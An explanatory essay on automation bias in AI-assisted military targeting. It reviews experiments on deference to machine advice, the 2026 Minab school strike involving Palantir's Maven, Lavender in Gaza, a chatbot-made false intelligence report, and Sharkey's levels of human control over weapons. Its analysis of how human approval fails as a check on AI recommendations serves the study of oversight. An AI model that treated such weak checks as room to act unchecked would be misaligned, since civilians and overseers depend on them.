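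Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half of the time. But twelve trials gave them little evidence. In about a quarter of sessions, a robot with 80 per cent accuracy would disagree with a 72 per cent accurate person on six or more of the 12 trials. Many participants also doubted themselves. Someone who thought she was right only 55 per cent of the time would expect between five and six disagreements with such a robot, so six would not have looked suspicious.

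The chance of being right also varies from one trial to the next, and people took this into account. In the first experiment, when people kept their answer after a disagreement, they had rated their confidence in it at 66 on average, compared with 49 when they changed it. They were no surer of the new answer, rating their confidence in it at 48.

When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time, agreement from an adviser with 80 per cent accuracy raises their chance of being right to 91 per cent, but agreement from a robot that guesses leaves it at 72 per cent. In a command post, such false reassurance would be harder to notice than a reversed decision, because the officer would still do what she had planned, with fewer doubts.

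Even experts should sometimes defer completely to a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy pilots launching from an aircraft carrier in an F/A-18. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. For these pilots, q is well above p. An officer without comparable figures for a targeting program doesn't know whether to follow or overrule it.

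The drone experiments show that people often defer to a machine whose accuracy they don't know. Every robot gave random advice, so the experiments don't show whether people could tell a good adviser from a bad one. They also don't show whether people trust machines more than they trust other people, because nobody received advice from a human.

### Simulated deaths and untrained participants

To make participants take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also told participants that any enemies they spared would kill civilians, so withdrawing every time would not protect the innocent. Participants said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously. They were also less willing to give up the answer "civilians" than the answer "enemies", which suggests that the imagined deaths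 mattered to them. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people might resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire.

But nobody could die, and participants got the same course credit or $4.50 however well they did. They could also consult only their memory and the robot. An officer who doubts a program's recommendation may be able to look at the footage again, ask another analyst or wait. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real target identification and call for tests with soldiers, police officers and paramedics.

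Participants also couldn't answer "I don't know", although that is often the right answer for someone choosing targets. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to give this answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to a system that is usually right.

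### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared advice from an AI with advice from a human and asked whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. People who know nothing about AI would be averse to it. People who know a little would show automation bias, because they think they understand AI but haven't learned where it fails. Those who know the most would rely on it about as much as is warranted. The idea comes from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject are overconfident about it.

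Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose distinguishing features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The suggestions were sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training.

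The researchers measured three kinds of background in AI: familiarity (having heard or read about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (having programmed or used AI applications). The table shows the probability, predicted by their statistical models, that people with different backgrounds would switch answers after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
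|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but the differences are modest. On the combined measure, it rises five percentage points and then falls nine. The models included the square of each measure, so they fit a smooth curve to the data. The raw averages also rise and fall, so the models didn't create the pattern, but the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. Only 25 of 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions completely right.

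Horowitz and Kahn's main measure also counts switches to correct and wrong suggestions alike, so it shows reliance and not automation bias. By that measure, people with the most background in AI look more averse to it (16 per cent) than those with the least (20 per cent), although the theory predicts that those with the most would fall between aversion and bias. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at the answers that people who had done badly during practice changed after the AI's advice. The share of these changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased, which is better evidence for the theory than the curve.

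Overall, people switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn included rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone experiments, which covered only disagreements. If the advice was right half of the time, about half of the rounds involved a disagreement, and people switched in roughly 46 per cent of those.

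They had good reason to do so. On average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, although they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. With accuracy that low, almost any competent adviser is worth following. Those who had done worst in practice relied on the AI more. People with no correct practice answers switched more than 25 per cent of the time after its advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score.

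Participants paid less attention to what they heard about the adviser's quality. Calling the AI extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. People who generally distrusted AI hardly reacted to the description, while those who trusted it more did distinguish between the two versions. This is discouraging for armed forces that hope to prevent overtrust by telling operators how well a system has done in tests, though an actual error rate might influence operators more than the word "extensive".

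People switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an AI in training to be better than a human analyst in training.

### Chatbots, deadlines and "cognitive surrender"

A third set of experiments used a task with no military content. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from using a machine as an aid, as when someone uses a calculator for part of a problem while still thinking about the whole.

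Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is five. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and, just as confidently, the tempting wrong answer to others.

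In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. They were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for people without it.

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent better measures the harm it did. The experiment also did not measure how hard people were thinking, so somebody who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered.

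Even a chatbot that was wrong about half of the time helped people slightly. Their accuracy averaged about 51 per cent across the two kinds of problem, about five percentage points higher than without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), their business school's summary of the research, notes that deferring can make sense in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate.

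Their second experiment, with 485 people, matters most for the military debate because it gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Gupta (2026) cites the research in an argument about targeting software, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. Gupta writes that the odds of people accepting the chatbot's wrong advice instead of rejecting it were about three times as high under the time limit, but the experiment's own results look different.

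| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People in a hurry were no more likely to follow wrong advice. The tripled odds come from a later analysis that pooled all three experiments and found an odds ratio of 3.19 (95 per cent interval 1.03 to 9.88). That analysis compared following wrong advice with rejecting it *and* then finding the right answer. Time pressure reduced the share of people who rejected the advice and got the problem right by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent. It raised the share who rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong by about eight points, to 13.8 per cent. The share who followed the wrong advice therefore rose by only about four points.

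The deadline therefore mainly made people worse at solving the problem themselves. This fits the Belgian experiment, where time pressure did not make cadets and officers more likely to follow an AI's bad suggestions. If the same holds for targeting, giving officers more time will help only if they also have something to check the recommendation against.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Which one helped matters because officers who approve strikes presumably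 care about being right already, but may never learn whether the software identified a particular target correctly.

### Aversion to algorithms, and what officers do

Shaw and Nave cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) that found the opposite problem, in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They also cite work by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's. The two findings are compatible, because people may expect a lot from a machine at first and lose trust in it when it falls short. The participants in the drone experiments never saw the robot make a mistake, so they had no such reason to lose trust in it.

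The largest experiment on soldiers and targeting, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI decision-support system used for targeting. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiment found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

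Whether the aversion was a mistake depends on how accurate the system was compared with the alternative. Under the law of war, officers should demand more evidence before a strike that may kill many civilians. Greater acceptance of the AI's advice is an improvement only when the advice is good. In the robot evacuation experiments, an explanation could persuade people to follow a robot for no good reason.

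Aversion to automation can also cause deaths. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) count the *Vincennes* disaster as an example, because the crew rejected their system's correct identification of an airliner. The researchers gave the aircraft task from the nine-country survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and better calibrated trust. Defense One (2026) reports that they were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

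This fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory that people who know more about AI use it better, but it can't prove that the academy's teaching made the difference. Cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their knowledge of AI, including their interest in questions about enemy aircraft. They also took part in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn finished the public survey, and many people got used to AI in between. The 236 cadets were volunteers from a group of 529, and none had yet served as an officer.

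Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of automation bias by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits Hawley's point about monitoring a machine that almost always works, and it means that an army's soldiers could make more of these errors with a reliable robot than with one that guesses.

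Research on senior officers has mostly measured their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that would help commanders make strategic decisions. In this conjoint experiment, officers judged invented systems whose features varied at random, so that the researcher could estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust depended on a combination of the system's technical features, how the military would use it, and oversight. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which reports a survey of senior officers, warns that a lack of trust can slow target approval and so cancel out the speed the technology was meant to provide.

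These surveys suggest that officers don't trust AI indiscriminately, but they don't show how officers behave when given a real recommendation. The Israeli experiment also conflicts somewhat with accounts of the war in Gaza. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, refers to reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies suspected fighters, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. But if the reports are right, soldiers may be more careful when researchers are watching, or have less chance to be careful when they have thousands of targets to get through.

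## The 2026 strike on the Minab school

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

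Other counts differ somewhat. SAN reports that Iranian state media put the toll at at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist saying that only Iranian government sources had confirmed any figure. Drop Site News reporters have since spoken to teachers, parents and first responders and, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), reached the same total as Amnesty.

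### A school in the target database

US forces choose targets from MIDB, an official database that dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The database listed the Minab site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The site had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images in NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) and later reports show that it changed over several years. An earlier Bloomberg story, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), describes what US analysts did about the changes.

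| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base are in one compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database |
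| February 2026 | The site goes into the Maven Smart System as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school |

The New York Times found that targeting officials had used images about seven years old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says these images did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the playground that was visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it. In that case, newer images alone might not have saved the school.

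The missiles seem to have been accurate. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the strikes on the compound were very precise and hit almost all its buildings. They also hit a health clinic that had been walled off from the base between 2022 and 2023. If planners were using an old description of the whole site, one would expect the targets to include both the clinic and the school, which stood on former military land.

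### From the database to the missiles

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. In the year before Bloomberg's investigation, the Pentagon had made it central to how US forces work. The Minab site went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day.

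In earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in minutes. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* adds that staff had a few days for work that used to take weeks or months, and reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in that time.

People still reviewed the targets. The Minab site passed through several stages of the "kill chain", the US military's term for the sequence from selecting a target to striking it. These stages involved intelligence analysts, specialists in satellite images, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators who reviewed databases, images, messages and computer logs found that those involved had been highly confident that the site was military. But if all of them relied on the same database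 entry, their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion. The Patriot batteries that confirmed each other's false missile track in 2003 may have had the same problem.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, has said that humans kept the final say over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show that an AI decided by itself to attack the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't show that Claude suggested the school, and a person using the same database could have made the same mistake.

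### What staff thought Maven would check

The most important evidence about trust is a few sentences in the Los Angeles Times story. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some of these staff expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about possible targets. It isn't clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

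Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. Maven may have done everything Palantir designed it to do, while some of its users counted on a check that it didn't perform. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that Maven lacked such a check before, at least in the same form. It also makes the staff's expectation seem more reasonable, since the check was technically possible.

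The Central Command staff who expected a warning apparently took the lack of one to mean that the record was sound. This mistake differs from accepting a wrong answer. A student in Skitka's flight simulator who obeyed a false prompt could check it against a gauge, but the staff had no answer about the record's age to check.

Their mistake was closer to the errors of omission in the same experiment, except that Skitka's aid was supposed to announce the events that students missed. If Palantir is right, Maven was never meant to check the age of intelligence, so the staff trusted it too much for that function, however well it performed its others. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity. An officer who had seen Maven combine maps and sensor data correctly for months had good reason to trust it to do that again, but no reason to think it compared the date of a photograph with the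 date of an attack.

An invented example shows how much the false belief could matter. Suppose 10 records in a list of 1,000 wrongly describe a civilian building as military. A program that flags nine of them and no other records leaves 991 unflagged, one of which is wrong. An officer who thinks she has such a program will put the chance that an unflagged target is civilian at about one in 1,000. If the program makes no such check, the chance is one in 100, so she could reason carefully and still underestimate the danger tenfold.

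Telling operators how accurate a system is wouldn't correct this mistake, because the figure would describe a different task. They would need to know which checks the system makes and which it leaves to them. Even that might not be enough, since Skitka's students relied too much on their aid even though they knew it could miss events.

The evidence is limited because the officials were anonymous and the published account doesn't say how many staff expected Maven to flag old information or whether any handled the Minab record. People may misremember what they believed before a disaster, or find it convenient to say they thought the software would catch the error. Computer logs could show whether anyone opened a recent image of the school, but if nobody did, they wouldn't show why. To measure the effect of the belief, researchers could give trained staff the same outdated records, tell half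 of them that the software checks dates and the other half that it doesn't, and count how many in each group look at newer images.

### Warnings, staff cuts and haste

CNN's July reporting seems to point the other way. According to Aydogan (2026), CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform did warn users to recheck old information, but senior commanders set the warnings aside because they wanted to move quickly. One source told CNN, "It was obviously old info." Two others said setting the warnings aside contributed directly to the strike on the school, SAN reports.

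If the Minab record carried such a warning, the commanders who ignored it overrode a correct warning from a machine, rather than trusting a machine too much. The two accounts are compatible only if they concern different people or different parts of the system. Commanders might have seen warnings and approved the targets anyway, while staff using Maven assumed that any target they saw without a warning had passed a check. The published reports don't settle this.

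The warnings may also have been hard to act on. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites largely unverified. According to CNN, much of the intelligence for the first strikes was more than ten years old. If a large share of the targets carried the same warning, commanders couldn't have used it to identify the few that were schools or clinics. They could still have left unverified targets off the first day's list.

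Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials look at new images and at any disagreement about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it would be "unthinkable" for attacks planned for the first day of a war. The Decoder notes that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the command used vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven programme, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

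Staff cuts removed another possible check. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing harm to civilians, cutting the combined staff of several by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although SAN reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The team didn't review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners decided not to involve it. Such reviews weren't compulsory, but they had become routine. The Los Angeles Times story doesn't settle whether a review would have caught the error, but someone mapping the civilians around the base would have had a good chance of finding a school that operated openly.

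Nobody corrected the record between 2019 and the weeks before the war, although people reviewed the building several times in those years. Time pressure clearly limited what everyone could check, but it can't explain this earlier failure, and neither can trust in Maven, which had only recently become so important. Part of the problem was that at least two tools analysts used to record what they saw weren't connected to the target database. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the database's deficiencies long-standing. Its planned replacement is years behind schedule.

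The military couldn't have fixed all this in a few days. When it updated several thousand North Korean targets from 2017 onwards, the critical ones alone took more than a year. Before the attack on Iran, it could delay, drop unverified targets, or accept a greater risk of error. The United States was choosing when to start. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer quoted by The Free Press Journal, distinguishes rushing to hit planned targets from responding to an attack with no time to plan.

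The outdated record is therefore the best-supported cause. Overtrust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught the error in the last days before the strike, but so may haste, the cuts and the decision to set warnings aside. These causes could also have worked together. Extra time wouldn't have helped an officer who thought Maven had already checked the dates, and without it she might have been unable to check them even if she had known that Maven hadn't.

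### An inquiry without a published report

Within hours of the strike, some Pentagon personnel knew the United States was responsible. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran without evidence, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. WBOI reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible.

Cooper ordered a full investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The investigators submitted their work in April, but Central Command was still reviewing it in June. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed CNN's report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released the main report when Bloomberg published its investigation in September, though officials said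 it had been nearly complete for months.

In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold back the report on the strike until after the November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian regional site citing The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not given the causes of the strike. The evidence about Maven therefore still comes mainly from anonymous accounts.

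A UN fact-finding mission reached a legal conclusion sooner, finding in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, as an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure went beyond negligence. The mission's report isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The staff's confidence that the site was military would probably protect them from a charge of deliberately attacking civilians, for the reasons Coco gives, but it doesn't show that they checked enough. If the Pentagon blames only the staff who used Maven, they may become a moral crumple zone for decisions that others made about staffing, databases and time.

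### Lavender in Gaza

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's users misunderstood what the system checked. Users of Israel's Lavender program allegedly approved its suggestions even though they had reason to know that some were wrong.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions early in the Gaza war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The magazine reported that operators often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

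The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that attacking it is lawful.

If the magazine's figures are right, a quick check that a target is male would miss most of Lavender's errors, because it cannot detect a man wrongly identified as a fighter. Operators who approved every target that passed this check would have let through most of the wrong suggestions, up to one target in ten. But this need not mean that they trusted Lavender more than its accuracy warranted. An officer might believe correctly that it was right nine times in ten and approve its suggestions because his commanders had accepted that error rate. Better calibrated trust would not change his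 decision, but a rule requiring stronger evidence before each attack might.

A quick approval is therefore weak evidence of overtrust by itself. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm the work of an analyst who has spent a day on a target, but far too little if nobody else has examined it. The Israeli military and the magazine disagree about the work done before approval.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

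In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, people did catch an AI's mistake before anyone got hurt. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship.

An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

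Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely, worked out that AI had produced the report's contents, and found the error. They called off the boarding, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

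Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst reasonably well, because the analyst passed on a machine's wrong answer. But according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added a wrong interpretation, or what checks anyone made before the report reached the people planning the operation. An analyst who checked the answer against the manifest and misread it would have made an ordinary mistake in analysis.

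The commanders made a different mistake. They had a document in the usual format and could reasonably assume that a trained person had assessed its evidence. Like the staff who expected Maven to flag old information, they may have relied on a check that nobody had made, but they probably expected a human colleague to make it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

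Several things may have made this error easier to catch than the one at Minab. Officials were considering one ship rather than more than 1,000 targets, and they could go back to the intelligence behind the report. The risk of a conflict with China gave them a strong reason to look again. None of the accounts establishes which of these mattered. The check came very late, so it's poor evidence that the review system worked well. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them.

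The case rests on four anonymous sources. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One success also cannot show how often people catch such errors, because nobody outside the military knows how many false reports went unnoticed.

### Machines without a human form

Maven, Lavender and the analyst's chatbot have no faces or bodies, so if people relied on them too much, a human form can't have been necessary for that. This fits the experiments in which human-likeness affected people's stated trust more than their reliance on a machine. Since Maven doesn't look human, redesigning it to look less human would make little sense as a response to Minab.

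Anthropomorphism could still have played a part, since it doesn't depend on a human form. An officer who expects Maven to notice an old photograph may think of it as a careful colleague, or as something like a spellchecker with a feature that marks old files. Both beliefs would lead her to skip the same check. An interviewer could tell the beliefs apart by asking what Maven would do with an error that no feature covers, such as a recent, correctly dated photograph of a hospital labelled as a barracks. An officer who thinks Maven understands what it processes should expect it to flag the mistake, while one who only assumes it has a date-checking feature should not.

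The chatbot answered questions in ordinary language, which made it more human-like than a list of targets and may have made its conclusion more convincing to the analyst. But the commanders who prepared to board the ship read a standard intelligence report, so the chatbot's manner can't have persuaded them directly.

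## Rules that rely on a human to check the weapon

US commanders say that humans made the final decisions on targets in Iran, but this protects civilians only if those humans would notice a bad target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

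Noel Sharkey, one of the two Sharkeys who wrote about deceptive robots, had made a similar argument years earlier, based on psychology. He has a doctorate in experimental psychology and became a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield. In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) argued that research on human decisions should determine what kind of control people need over weapons. He accepted a role for computers in targeting and wanted to combine their strengths with those of people. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) condensed the argument for diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

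### Automatic and deliberative reasoning

Sharkey distinguishes *automatic* reasoning, which is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle, from *deliberative* reasoning, which is slower and suits decisions that need thought. Daniel Kahneman calls them System 1 and System 2 in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). People start with automatic reasoning and can override it by deliberating. But deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline can easily disrupt it.

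Sharkey lists four weaknesses of automatic reasoning. One is that it suppresses doubt, so an observer sees an ambiguous figure as a fighter. Another is that it invents causes and intentions. In his example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and concludes that they are loading rifles. Heider and Simmel's students inferred intentions from even less, seeing fights and chases among cardboard shapes.

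Automatic reasoning also tends to accept suggestions, which is how Sharkey explains automation bias. Finally, people who reason automatically build a story from the evidence in front of them without asking what is missing. A man firing a rifle looks hostile to anyone who hasn't seen that he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. The staff who assumed the Minab record was sound because Maven had not flagged it may have made this mistake.

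### Five levels of control

Sharkey adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
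| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects the third level because of automation bias, even though nothing happens until a person says yes. He cites an experiment by Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the software's recommendations were wrong, people who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

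That result covers only the cases in which the machine was wrong. Skitka's flight simulator also included events on which the machine was right. Students who had an automated aid handled an average of 88.67 of 100 events correctly. They would have handled 88 correctly if they had obeyed every prompt and done nothing else. They caught nearly half of the aid's 12 errors, but made about five errors of their own on events that the aid had announced correctly.

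The students' supervision hardly changed the total number of errors, but it did change which errors occurred. They refused about two of the six false prompts. If each false prompt had been a recommendation to bomb the wrong building, they would have spared about two buildings. Approval is therefore a weak check, but removing it would probably lead to more deaths. Replacing it with real deliberation might save more lives.

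Sharkey also objects that a veto conflicts with the law of war, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Under a veto, the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. His example of a hurried veto is the Patriot shootings, which he misdates to 2004. But the crew fired at the Tornado, so that shooting is better evidence against requiring human approval than against a veto.

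Choosing a target can also differ little from approving one. Sharkey warns that people may accept whichever target is at the top of a ranked list. An officer who has to choose hundreds of targets from a list in a few days may give each one no more thought than an officer who approves them one by one.

The guideline ends with conditions that every attack should meet. The commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice changes there, think actively about the attack, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Taken literally, "full" awareness would rule out a lot of ordinary artillery fire, in which nobody at the gun can see the target. Sharkey would have to accept that consequence or require only adequate awareness, which is hard to define.

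### Does more time to think help?

Psychologists still argue about the distinction between the two kinds of reasoning, which Sharkey calls well established. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that the features of each supposed kind don't reliably go together. An experienced driver, for example, brakes quickly and with little effort, but does so on purpose. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a narrower version in which deliberation is reasoning that uses working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. They think deliberation is usually slower, but they don't define it by its speed.

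The evidence for automation bias doesn't depend on this debate about how many systems the mind has, because the students in Skitka's study did obey most of the false prompts. Sharkey's remedy is more open to challenge, because it assumes that people who have time to deliberate will use that time to correct their first reaction.

In *Fast Logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) tested whether people need time to think to solve reasoning problems. They asked people for an immediate answer and then let them think it over. Most of those who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers about as often without a deadline as with one. Both experiments used puzzles, in which extra time brings no new evidence. An officer with an extra hour can ask for a newer photograph, which may help more than thinking harder about the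 old one.

Giving an operator more time may not prevent automation bias. If people miss errors because they are attending to other tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, she may be deliberating carefully about something else when the wrong target appears, and the extra time helps only if she spends it on that target.

### Trained crews

Quick judgement can be sound, especially among experts. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, had differed on this, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has learned them through long practice with feedback.

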